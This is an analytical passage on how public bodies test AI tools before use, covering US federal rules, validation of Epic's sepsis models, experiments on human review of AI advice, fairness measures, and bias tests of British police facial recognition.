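The United States has the most explicit testing requirement for a public body that buys AI. It comes from memorandum M-25-21, in which the White House's budget office, OMB, told federal agencies in April 2025 to adopt AI faster but required minimum precautions for "high-impact" uses. In these uses, the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that many uses are high-impact, including deciding eligibility for benefits, detecting benefit fraud and identifying criminal suspects.

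Before deployment, the agency must test the tool in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. If the supplier will not provide access to the model, code or data, the agency must still test the tool. It can send the system queries and study the answers, or give the supplier test cases and obtain the results. Sending queries is safer, because an agency that hands over its test cases depends on the supplier to run them honestly and may not be able to reuse them. OMB separately warns agencies to make sure developers have not trained a system on the data used to test it, since this can make the system look more accurate than it is.

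The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the tool's expected benefits with the existing process, describes the data and considers effects on civil rights. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system looks for gaps, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must continue monitoring the tool after launch. But no separate rule requires it to compare error rates between groups before use, so it could test overall accuracy thoroughly and address discrimination only in the written assessment.

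These requirements have two main exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, although the agency must still apply the precautions where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. The agency must safely switch off any high-impact system that has neither the precautions nor a waiver. Canada does not exempt pilots that affect real people. In *Bridges*, the judges thought a trial might make gathering information even more important.

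### What American agencies have reported

Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. Their 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI but omits those of the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 1,818 of the uses were deployed or in pilots, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445 high-impact uses.

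It is unclear how many other uses should be labeled high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided that 110 further uses were not high-impact, even though they fell into categories presumed high-impact under the memorandum. That is about one for every four uses that kept the label. Around the April deadline, some agencies also removed the label from uses that had it.

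Some of these changes may be correct. NASA, for example, told FedScoop that it had looked closely at three possible high-impact uses and found that none met the criteria. But many agencies justified their decisions by arguing that AI was not the "principal basis" for the outcome. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, calls that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI plays any part in the decision-making process.

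Friedler's question is close to the one Canada uses, and it suits assisted decisions better than the American definition does. The American definition can apply even when a person makes the final decision, but an official who reads a risk score along with six other documents can always say the score was not the main reason. An agency that accepts that claim does not have to run the tests that might show how closely its officials' decisions follow the score.

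Little public evidence shows whether agencies took the precautions for the 445 uses. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of what agencies disclosed, found that for each required safeguard, roughly seven in ten of the 41 reporting agencies gave no information. An agency may have done the work without recording it, and one with no high-impact systems would have nothing to record. The figure is therefore better evidence of poor reporting than of missing tests. Friedler noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs gave less detail about its risk management than it had the year before.

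### Whether developers or deployers should carry the burden

In its September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it, so that developers cannot pass liability to weaker deployers.

This argument is persuasive about the risks that come from how a system is built. Three hundred councils cannot each investigate the same product's training data, and it would be wasteful if they could. A small council is also unlikely to persuade a large software company to rewrite its standard contract. A law requiring developers to test their products and disclose the results would help these councils far more than another duty to assess things they cannot inspect.

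A developer cannot do all the checking, because it does not know how each council will use its product. If deployers had no duties, nobody would have to look for problems that arise only in use. Deployers' duties also influence developers. If a council cannot lawfully use a tool without error rates for different groups, it has to ask for them, which gives suppliers that want to sell to councils a reason to produce them.

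The EU's division of labour is broadly sensible, because the developer tests the product and the deployer examines its use. But the deployer can complete its examination in writing, without testing anything. The American memorandum fills that gap by requiring the deployer to run its own test, and Canada's directive protects the access that some tests need. A British law could combine these approaches by requiring developers to disclose test results for each group and deployers to try the tool on a sample of their own past cases.

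### Rules for private companies

The duty of sufficient inquiry binds bodies that exercise public functions, so it usually does not apply to a bank or an employer. The Canadian directive and the American memorandum do not apply to them either. Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy, released that June, announced no general AI statute. For most private deployers, the main requirements come from data protection, discrimination and employment law.

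In the UK, Articles 22A to 22C and the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment apply to companies as well as councils. The ICO has been unusually specific about recruitment. According to Mondaq's *UK Data Regulator Calls for Review of Automated Recruitment*, it expects employers that automate hiring decisions to test regularly for bias and review the results every month. Neither the testing nor the monthly review is in the statute, so an employer could dispute the details. Councils that score benefit claims could reasonably use the same schedule.

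The Equality Act also prohibits employers and service providers from discriminating. If a hiring tool puts women or older applicants at a particular disadvantage, the employer has to show that using it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Private companies do not generally have the public sector equality duty, so they do not have to investigate in advance as the police did in *Bridges*. But an employer that has never compared the tool's results between groups will find it hard to justify those results to a tribunal.

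Few laws require a private deployer to obtain a specific test before using an AI system. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will apply to private deployers of high-risk systems, but most will be exempt from the assessment under Article 27. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *What US Employers Need to Know About AI Hiring Bias Laws*, advises American employers that recruit in the EU and UK to demand bias audits from their suppliers. New York City goes further by prohibiting employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

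Negligence law could fill some of the gaps. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted in early 2026 on a draft statement about harm caused by AI. The draft started from the position that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be liable. Courts would have to apply ordinary law to the people and companies that build and use it.

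To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused them a kind of loss that the law compensates. Suppose a private clinic uses software to read children's X-rays without finding out that the supplier tested it only on adults, and the software misses a fracture. The clinic owes its patients a duty of care, and a court would ask whether a reasonable clinic would have checked. A *Tameside* case raises a similar question, but in negligence the court is not limited to asking whether the clinic's choice was irrational, and the child can recover damages.

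The two kinds of claim are more alike when they involve professional judgment. A doctor is not usually negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, provided that body's view withstands logical analysis. If respectable clinics commonly relied on a supplier's figures, that would help the defendant, much as a rational expert's support could have made the government's £33 million estimate defensible in the 2018 legal aid case.

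Negligence law is much less useful when software wrongly rejects someone for a job or a loan. Their loss is purely financial, and English law usually compensates such loss only if the defendant assumed responsibility towards them. An employer does not normally assume responsibility towards every applicant. These applicants would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law instead.

A company can often defend a negligence claim by showing that it took care to hire an apparently competent contractor. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), a club hired a stunt team for a fireworks display, and an explosion injured a volunteer helping the team. The Court of Appeal held the club liable because it had not taken reasonable care to check that the team was competent and safe. By analogy, a company buying AI for a dangerous task would be unwise to rely on the supplier's reputation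 without asking how the supplier tested the product.

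## Experiments on accuracy, stability and human review

A tool's overall accuracy can be high even when its results differ greatly from one council to another. It can also be high when the tool looks for something rare and raises many false alarms. Suppose a council receives 10,000 benefit claims a year, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. A tool catches 80% of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the other 9,800. Its overall accuracy is 94.7%, but only 160 of the 650 claims it flags, about 25%, are wrong.

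If 1% of claims were wrong, 14% of the tool's flags would be justified, compared with 46% if 5% were wrong. Overall accuracy would stay between 94% and 95% across that range, so it is a poor guide to how useful the tool would be in a particular place. To predict how often a flag will be justified, the council needs both of the tool's error rates and an estimate of how many of its own claims are wrong. The supplier is unlikely to have that estimate.

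The error rates can also change, because they depend on how the software is configured, whose cases it handles and what staff do with the results.

### One model set up in eight ways

Louise Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how much a language model's configuration matters. She gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,200 questions that MPs had put to the prime minister between 1997 and 2008, and asked it to assign each to one of 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions for an academic project, so Yorke could count how often the model agreed with them. Public bodies do similar work. The British government, for example, is developing Consult, a tool that extracts themes from responses to public consultations.

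The default set-up included a description of each topic, a rule for choosing between topics and six worked examples. Other set-ups left out the examples, had the model reason before answering, added the historical period or the MP's party, or allowed free-text answers. An organisation could reasonably have chosen any of the eight set-ups. Their accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

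Different set-ups gave different labels to 291 of the 1,199 questions with a complete set of answers, or 24.3%. A buyer who saw only the scores would think the choice of set-up hardly mattered. Yorke's figures divide the questions into four groups.

| Result across the eight set-ups | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All matched the human label | 717 | 60% |
| Some matched it and some did not | 215 | 18% |
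| None matched it, and all gave the same other label | 191 | 16% |
| None matched it, and their labels varied | 76 | 6% |

The 191 shared disagreements are the most difficult for a deployer, because someone who ran the model several times and trusted the unanimous answers would have accepted all of them. The eight set-ups use the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

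Some of the human labels may be wrong or debatable. In March 2006 an MP asked about women facing violence from their partners, and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five of the eight set-ups chose "Law and Crime", while the other three set-ups chose "Social Welfare", and both labels are defensible. Other disagreements look more systematic. Of the 480 labels that the set-ups gave to 60 questions about public lands, 440 differed from the human coding. An average accuracy of about 70% does not show that the model almost always disagreed with the coders on one topic.

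Yorke also ran the default set-up five times without changing anything. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels, and 65 questions changed label at least once. The labels varied even though Yorke had set the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. An official who reran the model to justify one of those 65 labels might get a different one.

An evaluator can also make a model look better by choosing which questions to count. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all the set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. This excluded half of the questions about public lands. A council still has to handle ambiguous cases, even though a supplier might have good reasons for leaving them out of a test.

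### How many answers reach a reviewer

Many organisations plan to have a person check the software's least certain answers. Yorke simulated this by calculating a score for each answer from the probabilities that GPT-4o produces as it writes, and flagging every answer that scored below 0.99.

Under the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of the 1,200 answers, and 83.6% of the rest matched the human coding. When Yorke told the model to reason step by step, the same rule flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the rest matched. Across all eight set-ups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Even if reviewers had corrected every flagged mistake, about 126 answers would still have differed from the human coding under the default set-up, and about 370 under step-by-step reasoning.

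This does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident, because when a model reasons before it answers, the extraction program may read the probability at the wrong point in the text. The score may then have little to do with the final label. But a public body could make the same mistake, and checking that it had a review rule and a trained reviewer would not reveal it. Yorke also cites 2026 research by Hankyeol Kim and Pilsung Kang, who found that comparisons of models' confidence can change with the measurement method even when the answers stay the same.

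The results cover one task and one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Today's leading models are far more capable and might well agree with the human coders more often, but Yorke's results cannot show whether they would also be more consistent. The original experiment included a run with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, but Yorke lost those results when someone deleted the cloud environment that stored them. The five repeat runs took place about five months after the main experiment, so an unannounced update to GPT-4o may account for some of the differences between set-ups. A deployer would need to repeat the tests on the model version it plans to use.

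Yorke then examined 37 documents that set requirements or give guidance on AI in public services, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU. Both groups require or advise organisations to test AI before use, monitor it, retest it after changes and have people review its output when the stakes are high, but they leave most of the details open. A guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, but neither prescribes a measure of how far answers may vary. Yorke found no passage that specifically addressed raising a score by dropping disputed cases.

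A British testing framework suggests an example threshold: reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If a department applied that threshold to agreement with human coders, Yorke's default set-up would miss it by a wide margin on the full set of questions, but by no more than one percentage point after the disputed questions were removed. The British transparency template lets departments leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products. A department that doesn't know which version it tested will struggle to tell whether the test still applies.

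Yorke checked all the coding of these documents but reports no comparison with a second coder. The documents also describe what organisations should do rather than what they do. As a remedy, she proposes a short record for each use, covering the exact version and set-up, the cases the evaluators excluded, the changes in individual labels, the review rule, the person responsible and anything that nobody had tested. Nobody has yet tried the record in practice.

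### Trying a tool on local cases

Local validation is a trial of a tool on the deployer's own cases. In its most useful form, the tool scores each case as it arrives, while staff decide the case as usual without seeing the score. The deployer later compares the scores with what turned out to be true.

Much of the best evidence for testing an AI system before relying on its outputs comes from American hospitals. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version by 2021, when Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

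Epic measured the model by its area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold the team studied, the model sent alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

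In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the problem to Epic's definition of sepsis rather than to its calculations. He explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The imaginary homelessness tool has the same weakness because it predicts officers' past findings.

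By August 2025, researchers had published enough outside tests of Epic's tools to compare the results with Epic's own figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside tests |
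|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported, so suppliers don't always exaggerate. Accuracy also varied widely between hospitals, which the averages don't show. Across nine hospitals in one network, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Good results at a neighbouring hospital would have been little help to the hospital with the lowest AUC. Some of the studies covered unusual groups, such as patients with Covid or cancer, which may explain part of the variation. The true averages could also be lower, because researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

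Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Across 227,091 patient visits, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, which supports Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86. The second version also beat the first at every site.

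The four health systems still needed their own tests to use the model well. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to set the alert level at a score of 14 and another at 37, so the first would have caught fewer cases with the second's setting. At the settings that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The supplier also advises ignoring the model during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and a hospital that looked only at the AUC would not know that the model had given no usable warning for them.

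All four systems had adjusted the model to their own past data before using it, so the study doesn't show how the model performs without this step. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends adjusting it on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. A small hospital may not have that many, and a council may not have enough claims if its software needs a similar number.

Wong and colleagues could not run the new version silently, because the hospitals relied on its alerts to treat patients. This could have skewed the test, because the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert might prompt a doctor to place those orders. The model could then seem to have predicted sepsis when its own alert had helped to prompt the orders. The researchers thought this unlikely to have had much effect, since sepsis rates had not risen and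 the hospitals had already been using the first version's alerts. A silent trial before launch would avoid this problem, and Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run one, at the very least, before using a model on patients.

A council could do the same with a risk score. For a few months the software would score every new claim while officers applied their normal checks, and investigators would fully examine a random sample without knowing the scores. The difficulty is the cost of examining enough claims. If 2% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain only about ten wrong ones. If the tool flagged eight of the ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. If investigators examined 5,000 claims and the tool had flagged 80 of the 100 wrong ones, the range would narrow to 71% to 87%.

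Few councils would pay for 5,000 full checks. A council could instead check a larger share of the high-scoring claims and a smaller random sample of the rest, then adjust the results for the unequal sampling rates. Councils that use the same product could also combine their samples, although the nine networked hospitals show that an average may be badly wrong for some members of a group. Even a small trial would expose gross failures, such as a tool that flags a third of all claims.

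### How well people catch mistakes

A silent trial measures the software alone, but many deployers rely on an official to catch its mistakes. In *From Process to Evidence* (2026), James Bryan Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, identifies two rates that show whether an official relies on AI appropriately: how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

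In the benefits example, suppose officers review the 650 flagged claims and clear 60% of the 490 honest claimants and 5% of the 160 whose claims are wrong. That leaves 348 claims under suspicion, of which 152, or 44%, are wrong. This is a considerable improvement on the 25% before review, but 196 honest claimants are still under suspicion. If the officers cleared only 10% of the honest claimants, 441 would still be under suspicion, and in either case the council could truthfully tell a court that a person had checked every flag.

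Reviewers can catch invented material in an AI summary more easily than omissions. An official can check whether a medical letter quoted in the summary exists, but would have to read the whole file to discover that the summary left out an important letter. Williams concludes that reviewing the output can never be enough to catch omissions. This is a serious problem for summaries, which are meant to save people from reading the file.

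Researchers have found that people sometimes accept incorrect AI advice (automation bias) and sometimes reject correct advice (algorithm aversion). Both can occur in the same group. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Army cadets at West Point with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were not much more likely than the public to accept correct advice.

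The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments with working professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each was shown 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

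The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One had no AI. Another received recommendations from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

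The warning did little good. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

The recommendations nevertheless changed who succeeded. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, while the generic AI led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians. Human review can therefore fail even when reviewers ignore most of the advice, because a slight influence on each choice is enough to shift the overall result.

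Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their figures only partly support this, because participants' stated preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with or without AI. The task was also artificial, since recruiters do not normally hire strangers to do sums. In interviews afterwards, some participants questioned whether an AI could grade an interview at all.

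Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked more directly for selective deference, in which people follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants showed no sign of trusting an algorithm more than a human expert. The same was true in the second, with 904 people, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

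In their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found neither automation bias nor selective deference. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness might fade, and a council could not assume that its own officers would be equally careful.

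These results do not support the common belief that officials simply follow the computer's recommendations. This is little reassurance to deployers, because people who often depart from the advice may do so in the wrong cases. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research showing that people usually judge badly when to depart from an algorithm's recommendation. American judges, for example, regularly overrule risk scores and typically make the results worse by doing so. Green concludes that government policies assign reviewers tasks that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably.

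*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies finding that people may rely too heavily on software when tasks are complex or time is short, and that having to answer for their decisions reduces the problem. A housing officer with forty files to get through faces both complexity and time pressure. Whether the officer has to answer for accepting a bad recommendation depends on the council.

### Testing the reviewer before launch

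In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Tom Crick, a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, argues that a reviewer needs the information and authority that the ICO's draft guidance calls for, and also enough time to act on an independent view. A council can provide all of these and still not know whether its officers catch mistakes. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes that organisations test human oversight and not rely on it if it fails to prevent harm or makes the outcome worse.

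Before a council relies on its officers as a safeguard, it should run an experiment with the people who will do the job. The comparison suggested for the homelessness tool, between officers working with and without it, is a good basis. The council would assign officers to the two groups at random and give them the time they have on a normal day. It would also record what the tool recommended on its own, so that it could tell whether the officers had improved on those recommendations or made them worse.

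The files must include some that the tool gets wrong, and for summaries these errors should include omissions as well as inventions. The council would measure how often officers accepted correct output and how often they caught mistakes, and check whether either rate differed between groups of claimants. It should use the same software version, screen and rule for choosing which cases go to a reviewer as the live system. Otherwise officers might catch the mistakes they see in the experiment, while the live system sends them hardly any of the cases that contain mistakes. The council should also decide before the experiment what result would count as failure, because a poor result is easy to excuse once the contract is signed.

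The council has no perfect way to decide how many mistakes to include in the experiment. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, an officer who reviews 100 files will see about two mistakes, too few to measure how well the officer catches them. The council can add more mistakes, but officers who find one in every five files will soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. It could recruit more officers, or keep mistakes rare for some officers and common for others to see how much the frequency affects their checking.

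Officers also know they are taking part in a test. A two-day exercise cannot show how closely they will read the tool's output after six months in which it has nearly always been right, or whether they will still overrule it when a manager asks why their cases take longer. It also cannot show how claimants will react. Some honest people may abandon their claims when the council demands more documents, but an experiment on old files would count those cases as false alarms that an officer could have corrected.

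## Bias testing, with police facial recognition as the example

An evaluator can test a tool for bias by comparing its results across groups of people in several ways, and a tool that passes one comparison may fail another. British police facial recognition is a useful example because the National Physical Laboratory has published its tests in enough detail for others to check the arithmetic.

### Three ways to compare groups

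Suppose a council has two groups of 1,000 benefit claimants. In group A, 200 claims are wrong, and in group B, 50 are. A tool catches 80% of the wrong claims in each group and flags 10% of the honest ones. Its error rates are equal, so an honest claimant has the same 10% chance of being wrongly flagged in either group.

The selection rate, the share of a group that the tool flags, rightly or wrongly, is 24% in group A and 13.5% in group B. A third measure is calibration, whether a score means the same thing for everyone. For a tool that only flags claims or leaves them alone, calibration means precision, the share of flags that are right. Precision is 67% in group A and 30% in group B, so an officer who trusts every flag equally will wrongly suspect flagged people in group B far more often.

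The supplier could adjust the tool to equalise the precision or the selection rate instead. The table shows what would happen in group B if the tool still caught 40 of the 50 wrong claims.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal precision | Group B, equal selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 160 of 200 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 20 of 950 (2%) | 200 of 950 (21%) |
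| Selection rate | 24% | 13.5% | 6% | 24% |
| Flags that are right | 67% | 30% | 67% | 17% |

When precision is equal for both groups, honest people in group A are nearly five times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. If the council equalizes selection rates instead, it has to flag another 105 honest people in group B to match group A's total.

A better design would not remove the conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), derived an equation that links the measures:

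false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of claims that are wrong, v is the precision and s is the share of wrong claims that the tool catches. For group A, the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%. If two groups have the same v and s but a different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags an honest claim. Councils seldom know the true p for each group, because they check some claimants more closely than others.

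The Equality Act does not specify a measure, so the choice depends on the legal question. The complaint in *Bridges* was that the software might misidentify some groups more often, and testing that requires false positive rates by group. In a claim of indirect discrimination, selection rates are the natural first evidence of a disadvantage, and the organisation needs error rates and precision to justify that disadvantage. Calibration matters most for the duty of sufficient inquiry, because it affects how much weight an official should give a score.

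Selection rates can also reflect human choices. In 2025 South Wales Police officers used a phone app to scan the faces of 271 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned but about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested. They were about four times as likely as white people to be scanned relative to population, and about two and a half times as likely relative to arrests. Officers decided whom to scan, so neither ratio measures how often the software was wrong.

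### The live system in 2023

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), written for the National Physical Laboratory, tested the version of NeoFace that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. The Metropolitan Police relied on it in *Thompson and Carlo*. In July and August 2022, 405 recruits, mostly from agencies that supply film extras, mingled with the crowds at four police deployments in London and one in Cardiff. The recruits included some police cadets so that the test would include children.

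Mansfield later replayed the video against about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The recruits were not in this collection, so any match to a recruit was an error. The large list produced more false matches to analyse, and Mansfield could then scale the rates down to the size of real watchlists, which at the time had fewer than 10,000 faces. Unlike South Wales Police when it reviewed its own alerts, the laboratory also knew who had walked past the cameras, about 4,000 times in all.

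NeoFace's default threshold was 0.60. At that setting it recognised 85% to 89% of recruits when they were on the list, depending on how strictly it screened out poor views of faces. It falsely matched six or seven people. At 0.64 it made no false matches, but the recognition rate fell to 79%. At 0.56 the recognition rate rose to 94%, and the system falsely matched 33 people, of whom 22 were Black, eight were Asian and three were white.

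Mansfield judged the imbalance statistically significant at 0.56 but not at 0.60, and advised the police to use 0.60 or higher where possible. But none of the six or seven people falsely matched at 0.60 was white, although white recruits made 45% of the walks. If errors were random, the chance that none of seven people falsely matched would be white is 0.55 to the power of seven, or about 1.5%. This figure makes the result look more surprising than it is, because the comparison was chosen after the results were known. Still, given the pattern at 0.56, it is quite plausible that the same bias existed at 0.60 and that the test had too few errors to confirm it.

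The laboratory also found that the system recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was 0.051. This was just above the conventional limit of 0.05 for statistical significance, so Mansfield classed the system as equitable on this measure. A few more participants could easily have changed that verdict, although a missed match does not usually harm the passer-by.

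The Metropolitan Police said the study gave it the confidence to resume live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A police summary, Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, accurately reported that the live system had settings with no significant differences between groups. It also reported no variation at all when police searched for a face in a still photograph, but this was true only of correct matches. The software always ranked a recruit's photograph first when it was in the database, but 11 of the 17 people whose faces produced wrong matches scoring 0.56 or more were Black.

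### The Police National Database

These searches of still photographs are called retrospective facial recognition. An officer submits an image of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and the software looks for similar faces among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Police forces make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it published that December.

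The database uses software from a different supplier, Cognitec. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), evaluators reused photographs of 401 of the 2022 recruits. They ran 3,914 searches against about 180,000 images, with the recruit's own photograph removed. Any match above the threshold was therefore false, and the share of searches that returned one is the false positive identification rate. They ran another 3,513 searches with the right photograph included, to see how often the software found it.

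| Threshold | Right photograph found | False positives: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The gap between groups depends on the threshold and on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. At a threshold of 0.70, the rate of false matches for Black people is about four times the rate for white people, and the difference is 39 percentage points. At 0.80, the rate for Black people is well over 100 times the rate for white people, but the difference is only 5.5 points. Raising the threshold therefore increases the ratio even though far fewer Black people are falsely matched. The difference in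 points is the better guide to how many people a threshold will affect.

The very large ratio at 0.80 is also uncertain. The error rate for white recruits, 0.04%, has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) equal to the rate itself, as we would expect if one white recruit had produced all of that group's errors. Two more such recruits could have tripled the rate and cut the ratio to a third of its size. It is much more certain that a large gap exists, because the difference between white recruits and the others was far too big to be due to chance.

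These rates describe the person in the photograph that police submit, but a false match harms the person in the database whom the software wrongly suggests. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so whom the police search for affects who comes under suspicion. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. When the evaluators reweighted the searches to resemble national arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose from 4% to 29%. Both calculations used the same software and the same balanced test database. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

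### The raised threshold and its reversal

The Home Office knew about the problem long before it published the report. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that her department received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias that October.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, describes the police response based on internal documents. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

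That was a serious loss if most of the missing matches were correct, but the count of leads does not show whether they were. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven percentage points of correct matches. But the recruits' photographs were mostly clear, and blurred images from security cameras can produce low scores even for the right person, so the forces may still have lost many good leads. To find out, they could have followed up a sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed and counted how many were correct.

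Unlike South Wales Police in *Bridges*, the police here had a detailed test for bias. The equality duty did not forbid a biased setting, but the police could hardly weigh its effects without knowing how many extra useful leads it produced. A person harmed by a false match could also bring a claim of indirect discrimination.

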